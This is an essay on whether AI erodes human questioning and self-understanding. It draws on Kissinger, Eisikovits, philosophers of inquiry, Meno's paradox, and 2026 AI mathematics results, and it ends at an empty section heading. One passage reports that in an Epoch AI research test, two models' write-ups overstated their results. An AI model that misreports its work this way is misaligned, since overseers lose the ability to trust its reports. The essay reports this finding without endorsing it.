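# Whether AI endangers human self-understanding by answering questions faster than people can ask them

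## The claim and who makes it

Most warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) concern physical harm, loss of human control over machines, or damage to jobs and politics. Some writers think the gravest danger is a change in how people think and see themselves. Their combined worry is that machines now answer questions so quickly that people may stop asking them, and that the most important of these questions are about what a life is for and what to make of death. People who stopped asking them would still work and raise children, but they would lose some of their understanding of what they are.

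### Two senses of "existential"

Several of these writers call the danger "existential", a word with two meanings. In risk research, an existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The second part covers cases in which people survive but never recover, such as a world tyranny that nobody could overthrow. In philosophy, "existential" describes matters of human existence, such as having to choose, looking for meaning, and knowing that one will die.

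Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher who directs the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston, had both meanings in mind. In May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two months later, in *AI Is an Existential Threat*, Eisikovits (2023) replied that using AI does pose an existential danger, but "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense".

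An event can be existential in one sense and not the other. An asteroid that killed everyone in their sleep would clearly be an existential catastrophe in the risk researcher's sense, but nobody would have had time to think about the human condition. If people instead lived in comfort for ten thousand years and never wondered what the comfort was for, something would be lost in the philosophical sense. Whether a risk researcher should count that loss too depends on what "humanity's future potential" includes, which the definition doesn't specify.

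The claim about AI and self-understanding gets some of its force from the double meaning of "existential". Readers associate the word with the urgency of extinction, but here it describes a poorer way of living. Someone can agree that AI changes how people see themselves and still deny that the change belongs in the same class as a nuclear war, because that comparison needs a separate premise.

### Kissinger's two essays

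Henry Kissinger, former national security adviser and secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford, became interested in AI by chance. He was about to skip a conference session on AI when the speaker began to describe a program that was learning the board game Go by playing against itself. The program, AlphaGo, went on to beat the world's best players. Kissinger then held informal conversations with people in technology and the humanities, and in 2018 he published his conclusions in The Atlantic as *How the Enlightenment Ends*. He wrote that the Enlightenment began with philosophical ideas that a new technology, the printing press, helped to spread, whereas the present age has the technology but lacks the philosophy.

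He listed three concerns. AI may bring about results that nobody intended, because it lacks the context that people bring to an instruction. His example was Tay, a chatbot designed for friendly conversation that produced racist abuse. AI may also achieve what its makers intended but change human thinking and values in the process. Or it may achieve its goals without being able to explain how. The first concern is the standard one in AI safety, and the other two bear on human self-understanding.

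Kissinger used Go as his example of a change in human thinking. He wrote that a human player wanted to win but also to learn strategies that might be useful elsewhere in life. AlphaGo's only purpose was to win, and it did so with moves that no human had conceived. Kissinger added the example of a later program, AlphaZero, which played chess against itself for a few hours and reached a level that had taken humans 1,500 years. He objected that for people "the games are not only about winning; they are about thinking". He warned that if people treat the machine's calculation as thought, and copy it or simply accept its results, they may lose the ability to think for themselves.

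The example applies fairly well to questions. Someone who asks a question wants the answer and may also want what comes from looking for it, and a machine that supplies the answer satisfies only the first want. But Kissinger gave no evidence that Go players thought less after AlphaGo. He asked whether people might learn the new moves the machine had shown them, but did not pursue the question.

His remark about the meaning of life is brief, though it later became famous. He noted that some AI projects were building devices that generate a range of answers to human queries. He saw no harm in asking such a device for the temperature outside, but said that questions about "the nature of reality or the meaning of life raise deeper issues". He wondered whether we want children to learn their values from "untethered algorithms", then moved on to privacy. His concern in 2018 was therefore about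 who teaches children. He did not suggest that the answers would come too fast or that children would stop asking questions.

Kissinger also discusses speed elsewhere in the essay. He thought that the digital world's emphasis on speed "inhibits reflection", and that internet users rarely consult history or philosophy because they want information for an immediate practical need. His "most ominous concern" was that AI might master certain skills "more rapidly and definitively than humans" and so, over time, diminish human competence and the human condition itself. That passage is about how fast AI learns a skill, not how fast it replies.

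He thought the hardest and most important question was what becomes of human consciousness if AI surpasses its power to explain, and societies can no longer interpret their world "in terms that are meaningful to them". On his account, every civilization has had some way of making sense of the world: religion in the Middle Ages, reason in the Enlightenment, history in the nineteenth century, and ideology in the twentieth. His fear was that people would be unable to follow AI's answers. The claim about vanishing questions rests on nearly the opposite fear, that people will follow the answers so easily, and receive them so soon, that they stop looking for their own. Both could happen at once, but evidence that people cannot understand AI does not show that they are losing their curiosity.

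By February 2023, ChatGPT was in general use, and Kissinger returned to the subject in The Wall Street Journal with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean of computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their main example was now a machine that anyone could question and that replied "in literate text within seconds". Kissinger's fear about explanation became a contrast between knowledge and understanding. Their article, *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, argues that Enlightenment science moved step by step, and people could test and teach each step, whereas a system like ChatGPT gives the result without the steps and so "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding". In *The New Human-Machine World*, Berkowitz (2023), of the Hannah Arendt Center at Bard College, finds it historically ironic that knowledge is becoming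 humanly unknowable again, with an inhuman intelligence now in the place that God once had.

In their co-authored essay, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher also wrote that people who use their brains less and their machines more may lose some of their critical thinking and writing skills, and that the polish of the answers will make users trust them too much. They asked readers to reflect on "which questions must be reserved for human thought", but did not name those questions. This comes closer to the claim than anything in the 2018 essay, since it assumes that with some questions it matters who does the thinking. However, they also wrote in The Wall Street Journal that generative AI produces "philosophically profound questions" as well as answers. If that is right, the technology may prompt some of the asking that it is supposed to suppress.

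### Skills, learning and "spiritual death"

Eisikovits focused more on daily life, giving three examples of abilities and experiences that people consider essential to being human and that AI wears away.

Eisikovits's main example is judgment. People increasingly let algorithms decide whom to hire, who should get a loan and what to watch. Judgment depends on practice, so the fewer such decisions people make, the worse they are likely to become at making them. His second example is chance. People value coming across a place or a person by accident and looking back on the accident afterwards, but recommendation engines replace such accidents with predictions before anyone has gone looking. His last example is writing. He thought that ChatGPT was already driving writing assignments out of higher education, and that teachers would lose a key tool for teaching students to think critically.

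These are different kinds of loss. The decline of judgment is a prediction about a skill that researchers could measure, though Eisikovits reported no measurements. The loss of chance encounters is a loss of experience, even if nobody becomes less able. Little in the examples depends on speed. An algorithm that took a week to decide on a loan would still take the judgment away from the loan officer. None of the examples concerns death or the meaning of life. Eisikovits supplies the general idea that AI can leave the species intact but impoverish "our way of existing", as he put it in the version that Scientific American reprinted.

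In her philosophy column for Prospect in 2024, Sasha Mudd asked whether a fully automated world would be desirable even if the move to it caused no disruption or harm. She doubted it, because people value learning apart from the knowledge it yields. Finding something out slowly, she argued, teaches people to be patient with frustration and uncertainty, to weigh evidence, and to recognize how much they don't know. She wrote that a society that keeps looking for faster shortcuts to answers will weaken its capacity to learn, and she called a society without the virtues of learning "the gravest dystopian scenario", ahead of rogue AI and machines that take people's jobs. Her case for the value of learning is good, but she did not argue separately for this ranking, which comes in the column's final sentence.

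*The real threat of AI is spiritual*, the editorial in The Spectator's special AI issue of August 2025, uses stronger language. It starts from an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when asked whether the human race should endure, and ends by warning of "a kind of spiritual death as we outsource more and more to the machine". It does not explain what dies or how outsourcing kills it. Despite its headline, the editorial does not dismiss physical danger. It complains that politicians read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligent machines but failed to take them seriously, and it presents spiritual decline as a more immediate danger that the public might be readier to believe in.

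### The argument in four premises

None of these writers states the whole argument. It is possible to reconstruct one from what they wrote, as follows:

1. AI answers questions faster than people can pose them (the speed premise).
2. Where answers come that fast, people ask fewer questions or ask them less well (the displacement premise).
3. Asking certain questions, above all about meaning and death, is part of how people understand themselves (the self-understanding premise).
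4. The resulting loss would be great and lasting enough to be a catastrophe, distinct from other AI risks and worse than physical ones (the gravity premise).

Conclusion: the gravest danger from AI is the loss of human self-understanding, and not physical destruction.

The argument also requires that the questions people stop asking include the ones that matter for self-understanding. If fast answers only stop people from asking about things like bus times, the argument doesn't show any danger to self-understanding.

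The speed premise has the least support in the texts. Most of these writers never state it outright, saying only that answers come fast, or faster than a person could find them. That is a weaker claim, because a reply that takes two seconds still arrives after the question. The closest to the full premise is *AI and the Freedom of the Human Spirit* (2026), an opinion piece by Jan Ilhan Kizilhan, who has worked for decades with survivors of war and genocide. Kizilhan asks what happens to people who can get answers before they have learned to live with unanswered questions. Even in this case, the answer comes after the question, since the child in Kizilhan's example still asks but misses the search and the practice in doubt and patience that it gives.

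Displacement has more support. Mudd asked why anyone would bother to work something out when a faster route was available, and Eisikovits made a parallel point about judgments. Anne-Laure Le Cunff, a neuroscientist at King's College London, argued in a 2026 newspaper piece, quoted at length in Daily Nous' *Philosophy, Brain Studies, and the Value of Curiosity*, that tools that shorten the wait for an answer undermine curiosity. *The Best Questions Are Not Good* (Cooperman, 2026) gives the most exact description, based on the essayist's own habits. Cooperman reported that she now puts questions to AI all day, about her exercise bike, her stew, her geraniums and her husband's illness. She asks more questions than she used to, but she suspected that she had begun, without noticing, to favor those she was sure the machine could answer. Where she might once have mused about the meaning of existence,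 she now asks for descriptions of belief rituals in ancient Egypt. This is one person's suspicion about her own habits, and it counts against the idea that people ask fewer questions, though it supports the idea that they ask worse ones. It also supplies the overlooked step, because in her account the questions she stops asking are the deep ones.

The self-understanding premise predates chatbots. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt, in a passage that opens The Marginalian's *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2023), held that people who stopped asking unanswerable questions would lose the ability to make art and to ask answerable questions. Tonelli (2026), in *AI and the Changing Horizon of Human Meaning*, linked the premise to mortality, arguing that religious and cultural traditions interpret the mystery of life and death differently, but that in all of them it raises the question of what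 one's life means. Kizilhan traced religion, myth, literature and philosophy to the same source, and thought that a generation that always had answers available would relate to itself differently. Others start more generally from the value of being human, as Vallor (2024) did in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* when objecting to talk of "superhuman" machines.

The writers agree less about how serious the loss is than their titles suggest. Mudd valued learning so highly that the loss ranked above rogue AI. Eisikovits reached a similar ranking by rating the physical danger low, and described a loss that will impoverish the species but that it will survive. Kizilhan thought the change might matter far more than automation, job losses or surveillance, but did not compare it with extinction. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) did use the vocabulary of risk research, calling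 a slow and irrevocable decline of human autonomy a hidden existential risk. But autonomy is the capacity to run one's own life, and a person could keep that capacity without ever asking what the life was for.

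## What it means to answer faster than people can ask

The idea that AI answers questions faster than people can ask them is odd if taken literally, because an answer normally comes after its question. Whether it makes sense depends on what a question is, what counts as asking one, and which speeds are being compared.

### Questions and their possible answers

In *Questions*, a handbook chapter on the logic of questions, Groenendijk and Stokhof distinguish three uses of the word "question": a type of sentence, the act of asking, and the thing asked. When two hosts use different languages to ask who is coming to dinner, they utter different sentences and perform separate acts, but they may be asking the same thing.

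Logicians usually describe a question in terms of its possible answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, many theories start from Charles Hamblin's 1973 proposal that a question is the set of propositions that count as possible answers to it. A proposition is the content of a statement, which can be true or false. In 1984, Groenendijk and Stokhof proposed instead that a question divides all the ways the world might be into non-overlapping cells, one for each complete answer. Mathematicians call such a division a partition.

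The encyclopedia's example is "Who is coming for dinner tonight?" Suppose the only possible guests are Paul and Nina. Hamblin's set has two members, that Paul is coming and that Nina is coming, and both may be true. The partition has four cells: nobody comes, only Paul comes, only Nina comes, or both come. A complete answer identifies the cell that is true. "Paul is coming" rules out two of the four cells, so it is a partial answer, and "I don't know" rules out none. With ten possible guests, Hamblin's set would have ten members and the partition 1,024 cells.

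Partitions fit some questions badly. A person who asks where to buy an Italian newspaper wants to know of one shop, but on a partition theory a complete answer would list them all. Ciardelli (2017), in *Question Meaning = Resolution Conditions*, defends a later theory that equates the meaning of a question with what would resolve it, and naming one shop would resolve this question.

On any of these theories, a question can exist without anyone having asked it. For example, the question of how many people crossed a certain bridge on a certain morning in 1931 has a range of possible answers, one of them correct, even if nobody ever wondered. A machine could therefore answer a question that no one has asked. But the theories describe only what it is to understand a question, and a person can understand a question without caring about it.

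### Why asking is not yet inquiring

In *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017), Jane Friedman, a philosopher at New York University, treats inquiry as a state of mind in which a person has a question open and aims to settle it. She imagines a detective and a trash collector who pick up exactly the same items at a crime scene. Only the detective is inquiring into who committed the crime, because only the detective aims to find out. This state doesn't require constant activity, so a curious person may do nothing about a question for weeks and still be alert to anything that bears on it.

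Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, contrasts wondering what time a lecture starts with merely grasping the question. Someone who knows that it starts at noon still grasps the question, but it would be strange for them to go on wondering.

People can also ask a question aloud without inquiring. Habgood-Coote (2025), in *Asking a Question is a Proposal in Shared Inquiry*, gives the example of a teacher who asks a class for the capital of Mali. Another is Frederick Douglass, who in 1852 asked an audience what the Fourth of July was to the American slave and then answered the question himself. Both asked sincerely, and both already had an answer. People can also inquire silently, as when someone lies awake over a question. The number of prompts people type into a chatbot is therefore a poor measure of how many inquiries they make. A student who pastes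 in a homework question just to have something to hand in has asked it, but may not want to know the answer.

Other philosophers dispute parts of Friedman's account. *Friedman on suspended judgment* (2020) criticizes her claim that people suspend judgment about a matter if and only if they inquire into it. *Intentions and Inquiry* (2025) puts an intention to answer a question at the center of inquiry, in place of curiosity or wonder. On that view, someone who looks up a train time without any curiosity is still inquiring. Both Friedman's account and the intention account require more than uttering a sentence, and both allow that many people who type questions into a chatbot are inquiring, if only for a few seconds.

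Friedman also argues that people who know the answer to a question should not keep inquiring into it. If she is right, a fast answer that gives someone knowledge achieves the inquiry's purpose, and the inquiry can rightly end there. Anyone who objects to the speed must find the harm elsewhere, perhaps in how briefly the question was open. But a wrong answer can end an inquiry just as fast. Friedman cites the ancient skeptic Sextus Empiricus, who observed that people who think they know something assume their investigation of it is over.

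### Meno's paradox

A question can be open to someone only if that person can pose it. In Plato's *Meno* (reprinted in translation in Oklahoma State University's *Unit 3*), Meno fails several times to define virtue, then asks Socrates how anyone can look for a thing without knowing what it is. Socrates turns this into a dilemma. People who know the thing don't need to inquire, and people who don't know it can't, because they don't know what to inquire about. Wabash Center's *Meno's Paradox* restates this as a numbered argument and questions the premise that either you know what you're looking for or you don't.

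The dinner example shows what is wrong with that premise. A host who asks who is coming knows the four possibilities but not which one is actual. As Groenendijk and Stokhof put it, to know what a question means is to know what would count as the true answer in each situation, and this does not include knowing which answer is true. So the host can know what to look for, in the sense of knowing what would count as an answer, and still ask which answer is true.

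In the dialogue, Socrates replies with a story about immortal souls that recollect what they once knew, and then with a demonstration. He draws a square with two-foot sides and asks an enslaved boy how long the side of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, but that gives sixteen square feet when he needs eight. He tries three feet, which gives nine, and then admits that he doesn't know. More questions lead him to the diagonal of the original square. The boy could take part because he already knew something about squares and could see that sixteen was too many. Socrates adds that the boy would never have looked for the answer while he believed he had it.

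*The Possibility of Inquiry*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discusses Gail Fine's book on Meno's paradox. Fine sees two objections in Meno's challenge. People who have no idea what they're looking for can't aim at it, and they wouldn't recognize it if they found it. Someone with no information about where a friend lives, for example, could walk straight past the house. Fine thinks Plato's solution is that true beliefs are enough to start an inquiry, even if they fall short of knowledge. The reviewer doubts that this can be Plato's whole reply, since Meno seems to have distinguished true belief from knowledge already. Even if the reviewer is right about Plato, the solution may be sound.

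A person can ask a question while knowing little about its answer. Friedman points out that someone who has never heard of sulfur can still ask what the earth's core consists of. That person couldn't consider the answer "sulfur", but knows that the answer will name some material. Still, a machine can't answer someone who has no idea what to ask for, however fast it is. It can help a person make a vague question more precise, but the person has to start with some idea of what to ask.

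### Three readings of "faster"

The claim that AI answers questions faster than people can ask them could mean any of three things. It could be about latency, meaning that people spend less time waiting for an answer than they spend framing the question and taking in the reply. It could be about throughput, meaning that machines can answer more questions in an hour than people can ask. Or it could be about pre-emption, meaning that the answer reaches people before they have asked the question.

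Years before chatbots, search engines came close to all three. In September 2010, Google introduced Google Instant, which predicted the rest of a query and showed results while the user was still typing. The Register's *Google Instant* (2010) cited Google's figures that an ordinary search had taken about 25 seconds, with the user spending about 24 of them typing or choosing a result. Boulton's *Google Instant Search Demo* (2010) reported 9 seconds for typing and 15 for choosing. The machine and the network therefore took about 4% of the time, and most of the delay that Google could still remove came from the user.

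Google's announcement, *Search* (2010), estimated that Instant would save users two to five seconds per search and 11 hours in total every second. These estimates imply roughly 8,000 to 20,000 searches a second.

Marissa Mayer, then Google's head of search, said that Google Instant could show results "before you have had a chance to type your query" (Fortune, 2010). A user who typed "w" would see the weather. But users usually had a question in mind before they touched the keyboard, so Instant got ahead of their typing, not their question. Ben Gomes, a Google engineer, similarly told reporters that a suggestion would not change what people were looking for. The Register was less sure, and wondered whether Google was removing some of the thought from search. Gomes's point holds for people who know what they want when they start typing, but those with only a vague idea might settle for the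 nearest popular query.

An imaginary library that holds every true sentence shows that answers can exist without reaching anyone. It contains the answer to every question that has one, including questions nobody has thought of. If the library has no catalog, a reader might search for a lifetime without finding the right sentence, so it fails on latency, and its throughput is only what readers manage to find. It also fails on pre-emption, which requires someone to receive the answers, even though they all exist in advance. Every sentence is true, but readers still have to know which question they want answered to recognize the sentence they need. People with access to the library would have as much reason to ask questions as before.

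In Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the computer Deep Thought works for seven and a half million years on the Ultimate Question of Life, the Universe and Everything, then announces that the answer is 42. Nobody knows what the question was. Deep Thought is slow and gives only one answer, but in a sense it does answer before anyone has asked. By Hamblin's standard, though, it hasn't given an answer, because a bare number is neither true nor false. "42" makes a claim only as a reply to a particular question, such as how many guests are coming. In the novel, the characters who wanted the answer have to look for a question to fit it.

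Pre-emption is therefore possible only when people can tell which question an unrequested answer addresses. They usually can. Someone who hears that the last bus has left understands at once that this answers whether they can still catch a bus, even if they had not wondered about it.

### An illustration: reading time

In a hypothetical exchange, a model takes 5 seconds to answer a question, and the reader takes 75 seconds to read the answer, which is about 300 words at an ordinary pace. If the reader then asks the next question immediately, each round takes 80 seconds, so the reader can ask at most 45 questions an hour. At that rate, the model is working about 6% of the time.

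A faster machine would make little difference. If answers came instantly, the reader could get through 48 questions an hour instead of 45. At the original speed, if the reader needed 20 seconds to think of and type each question, the number would fall from 45 to 36. But if each answer took ten minutes, the reader would manage about five questions an hour, and the machine would be busy almost 90% of the time. Some requests to current systems, such as those for long research reports, do take that long, and for them the latency reading is false.

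The latency reading is true of ordinary chatbot exchanges, but it is a weak claim. It was nearly true of search engines in 2010, when the machine's share of the time was about 4%. It wasn't fully true because a search engine mostly returned a list of pages, and the user still had to find the answer in one of them. Chatbots now do much of that choosing and reading, which is probably a bigger change than the seconds saved.

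Measured by throughput, AI can answer far faster than people can ask. At 5 seconds an answer, one machine could produce 720 answers an hour, enough to occupy 16 readers, and companies run many machines at once. But each reader would still take in only 45 answers in that hour.

### Whether the questions run out

Answers often lead to new questions. A host who learns that Paul and Nina are both coming may want to know whether Nina eats meat. If each answer settles one question and opens an average of *b* new ones, a person's stock of open questions changes by an average of *b* − 1 per answer. The stock grows when *b* is greater than one and shrinks when *b* is less than one.

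Suppose the reader in the illustration starts with ten questions. If each answer raises two more, the reader has 55 questions after 45 answers, which take an hour. If only half the answers raise a new question, the reader runs out of questions after 20 answers, in a little under half an hour.

The stock grows only as fast as someone absorbs the answers. If the machine produced all 720 answers in that hour and a person read 45, the other 675 would open no questions for that person. Reading may not be enough either, since a person can finish an answer without taking it in. A new question is also open, in Friedman's sense, only if the person wants to settle it. A chatbot that listed ten follow-up questions under every answer would not raise *b* unless the user wanted to settle some of them.

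So fast answers don't have to use up people's questions. They could if they also lowered *b*, for instance if a smooth, complete-looking reply made readers think there was nothing more to ask. The value of *b* may also be higher for practical questions than for deep ones, which would fit Cooperman's account of her own habits.

### Which readings could support the displacement premise

The latency reading could help explain why people would ask worse questions. When an answer takes five seconds, people have little reason to work out beforehand exactly what they want to know, and they may think about a question only for as long as it takes to type. The reading gives no reason to expect fewer questions, since people who wait less have time to ask more.

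The throughput reading does little to support the premise for an individual, because answers that nobody reads don't replace anyone's questions. It might matter more for a community with a shared list of problems. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert presented ten open problems to a congress in Paris and later published thirteen more, hoping, as Habgood-Coote puts it, to focus collective attention on them. Recent AI results in mathematics make it easier to imagine machines solving such problems faster than people could add new ones. If the list shrank this way, people might lose interest in posing problems, or they might find that the solutions suggested better ones.

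Pre-emption gives the most direct support for the claim that people ask fewer questions, because the answer replaces the asking. This happens only when people receive an answer, understand what question it answers, and would otherwise have asked that question. A station departure board meets all three conditions. Passengers who can see the platform number don't ask staff for it, and they lose nothing of value by not asking. Assistants that offer answers unprompted could do the same for many more questions, but they would threaten self-understanding only if they also pre-empted the questions that matter to it. Those questions are harder to pre-empt than a question about a platform number, because a person who is told, without asking, what makes a life worth living may not accept the answer and may start to wonder about the question for the first time.

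## Whether AI research is running ahead of human questions

Mathematics should be the field where machines are most likely to answer more questions than people can ask. Mathematicians publish their open problems, so the questions can be counted. They can also write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, in which a program checks every step. Nobody then has to read a proof to know that it is right, so human reading speed doesn't limit the machine as it does in a conversation with a chatbot.

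### A count of resolved problems

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal versions of the company's Claude models. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the spacing of the prime numbers, was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong less than two weeks later, djbinder (2026) tried to measure how unusual the preceding months had been.

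The analysis ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, djbinder counted 32 as resolved in the previous six months, during a run of results by AI systems and people who relied heavily on them. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than 32 in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, and never more than four in one year. The recent pace is more than 60 times the earlier average.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. The analysis therefore does not support the idea that AI mostly finds counterexamples. One might suspect this because a single exception refutes a general claim and a machine can search through many candidates.

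Counting mentions measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, which may differ from how much it matters. For the benchmark in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), mathematicians instead judge the significance of each problem. Language models produced the ranking in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) by comparing problems in pairs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 90 of those 500 problems in a single OpenAI release in October. The fast pace is therefore probably not an artifact of counting mentions, although ProofAtlas also treats fame as part of importance.

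A more serious limit is that the analysis measures how fast old questions are disappearing, but not how many new ones the answers have raised. A problem that someone posed last month can't be in the top 100, however good it is, because it has had no time to collect mentions.

Still, famous problems can run out. As djbinder points out, professional Go players could keep competing with each other after AlphaGo beat them, but a theorem stays proved. Once the Riemann hypothesis has been proved, nobody else can be the first to prove it.

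### The Navier–Stokes problem

The nineteenth-century Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite somewhere after a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the question had been open for roughly 90 years. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, and the mathematician Charles Fefferman specified exactly what would count as a solution.

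OpenAI's answer, published on September 8, 2026, was that the flow can break down, or "blow up". TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) gave the headline figures of 10,000 agents and 88 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, that makes 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of nonstop work by a single agent. The speed came largely from running so many agents at once.

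The proof came with a Lean version, so mathematicians could be confident that it was correct, but it was harder to understand. They had had the proof for two weeks, almost four times as long as the agents took to find it, when NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that they had learned very little from the 166-page manuscript. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it was "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper was "not written for humans".

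On a partition theory of questions, "Can the flow blow up?" has two complete answers, yes and no, and everyone knew the right one on the first day. But mathematicians had also wanted to know why it was right, which was still an open question.

The answer also left open whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force acting on it. OpenAI's flow blows up under a smooth outside force, which Fefferman's description allowed. Answering the closely related question without a force took another ten weeks. In November, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, described a heavily AI-assisted proof by Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge that a fluid can blow up unforced. People may also have supplied part of the method for OpenAI's proof. Live Science reported Buckmaster's view that OpenAI took up the approach after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI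 denies having seen that work.

In this case AI was much faster than people at answering, but the question was already decades old. People had also decided what would count as an answer 26 years before AI produced one.

### Whether good problems are running out

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech and colleagues report that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. On average, a result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. So even on the biggest day for machine answers, the model had publishable results for fewer than one in ten of the problems it was given.

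Reading was the bottleneck, since a mathematician who spent two weeks on each of the 372 problems would need more than 14 years. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates that AI makes them about 50% more productive at mathematics, even though it can often do in minutes what used to take hours. At that rate, the work takes two-thirds as long as it used to, and if AI did its share instantly, the remaining steps would take up all of that time. One of those steps is understanding the result, which dynomight expects to limit how fast a person can do mathematics, however good AI gets.

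Answers that people understand can lead to more questions. In 1900 Hilbert asked for a procedure that would tell whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 mathematicians learned that no such procedure exists, and they went on asking the same question about solutions in fractions. OpenAI's release includes a 62-page paper that settles the question about fractions, and this answer need not end the subject either.

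AI solutions might lead people to new questions and uses, but only if people read the papers. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favorite trick of his, which replaces a geometric shape with an object from another branch of mathematics, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could not be farther apart. A reader who learns that a familiar method works on such different problems has a reason to ask where else it works. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) is confident that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 results would use them for all sorts of new things.

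A group of mathematicians called the Association for Human Mathematics objected to the release itself, stating that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson found this absurd, and imagined G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested all his strange new identities. In one sense mathematicians had asked, because they had published the problems. But Habgood-Coote holds that asking a question is a proposal to inquire together. If so, someone who publishes a problem may be inviting colleagues to join a search for the answer, and a machine that solves the problem overnight has not quite done that.

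The programmer Simon Willison's weblog carries a warning that good, fruitful open problems are being "mined in a non-renewable fashion" and could become scarce. This looks unlikely from the raw numbers, since the website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems for AI agents to attack, and 372 is less than 1% of that.

However, the number of open problems is the wrong measure, because anyone can produce them without limit. For example, someone could ask whether the digit of pi in position 10^1000 is odd, then ask the same about the next position. Both questions are clear, but hardly anyone wants to know the answers. A shortage would mean too few problems whose solutions would teach people something, and nobody seems to have counted those.

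A list of open problems can also improve as it shrinks. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, who left behind a great many, some of them ambiguous. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, the site changed 111 problems from "open" to "solved", though some of these changes only recorded older solutions. Bloom hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". That hope was reasonable when machines were solving the easier problems, but it is less secure now that they also solve the hard ones.

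### Where no program can check the answer

Most research has no automatic checker like Lean, so someone has to judge whether an experiment is well designed and whether its conclusion is overstated. Two tests from 2026 suggest that AI's advantage is much smaller in such research.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method.

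In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results.

Both tests are small, and the models keep improving. But in each test, people chose the question and the models failed to answer it satisfactorily. A shortage of questions is not yet holding AI back in this kind of research.

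### Who poses the questions

In *Can AI Prompt Us to Ask New Questions?*, Cohen (2026) noted in February that people had posed the mathematical problems AI had been solving, and that Erdős alone had posed a remarkable share of them. People also posed the Riemann hypothesis, the Navier–Stokes problem and Hilbert's tenth problem. Researchers are gathering more questions for AI through MICDE's *Scientific Challenge Atlas* at the University of Michigan, a project to map important scientific problems that reasoning and computing alone might solve.

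Machines have produced conjectures for decades. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that generated conjectures about networks of points and lines, and in 1988 the mathematician Fan Chung proved one of them. Graffiti could generate far more conjectures than anyone wanted to prove, so much of the difficulty was choosing which ones were worth proving.

Some mathematicians now let AI choose the questions as well. In *The End of Mathematics*, based on a talk at an OpenAI summit in August, Litt (2026) says that people can tell a coding agent to pick conjectures, resolve them and check the work. Some people produce several short papers a day this way. Litt also imagines a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics but progress stalls because hardly anyone reads the results, sometimes not even their named authors. He presents this as a future to avoid, and is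 optimistic.

Several of the trends he started from are real, though. Three groups found very similar proofs of the same conjecture almost simultaneously, and at least two of them had used AI. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have repeatedly solved the same problems. They seem to be working through the same list of human questions, because they would overlap less often if the models or the people running them were coming up with plenty of good questions of their own.

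Litt also reports that both questions and answers are declining on MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians help each other with research questions. The decline began before AI could have caused it, as people moved to other forums, but he attributes much of the fall since early 2025 to AI. Mathematicians may be asking as many questions as before, but asking a chatbot, where colleagues don't see them. Several colleagues have told him that they won't discuss unfinished work, because a model could complete the paper from a few key ideas. Here fast answers do suppress questions, at least public ones, but more because mathematicians compete for credit than because they have lost curiosity. A different way of giving credit might therefore help.

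In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) thinks that people keep one role whatever AI can do, because even a machine that proposes good questions "cannot decide what matters to *us*". He compares mathematicians who stop prizing difficult proofs to appraisers who mark down gold when someone discovers alchemy, which nobody would call cheating.

Braverman is right that a machine can't decree what people care about, but people can stop deciding for themselves. ProofAtlas already has language models rank problems by importance, and a mathematician who lets an agent pick conjectures has handed over part of the decision. Braverman's argument establishes that the decision belongs to people, but not that they will keep making it. He sees this danger, which is why he calls human agency a responsibility.

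### Whether good questions are harder than answers

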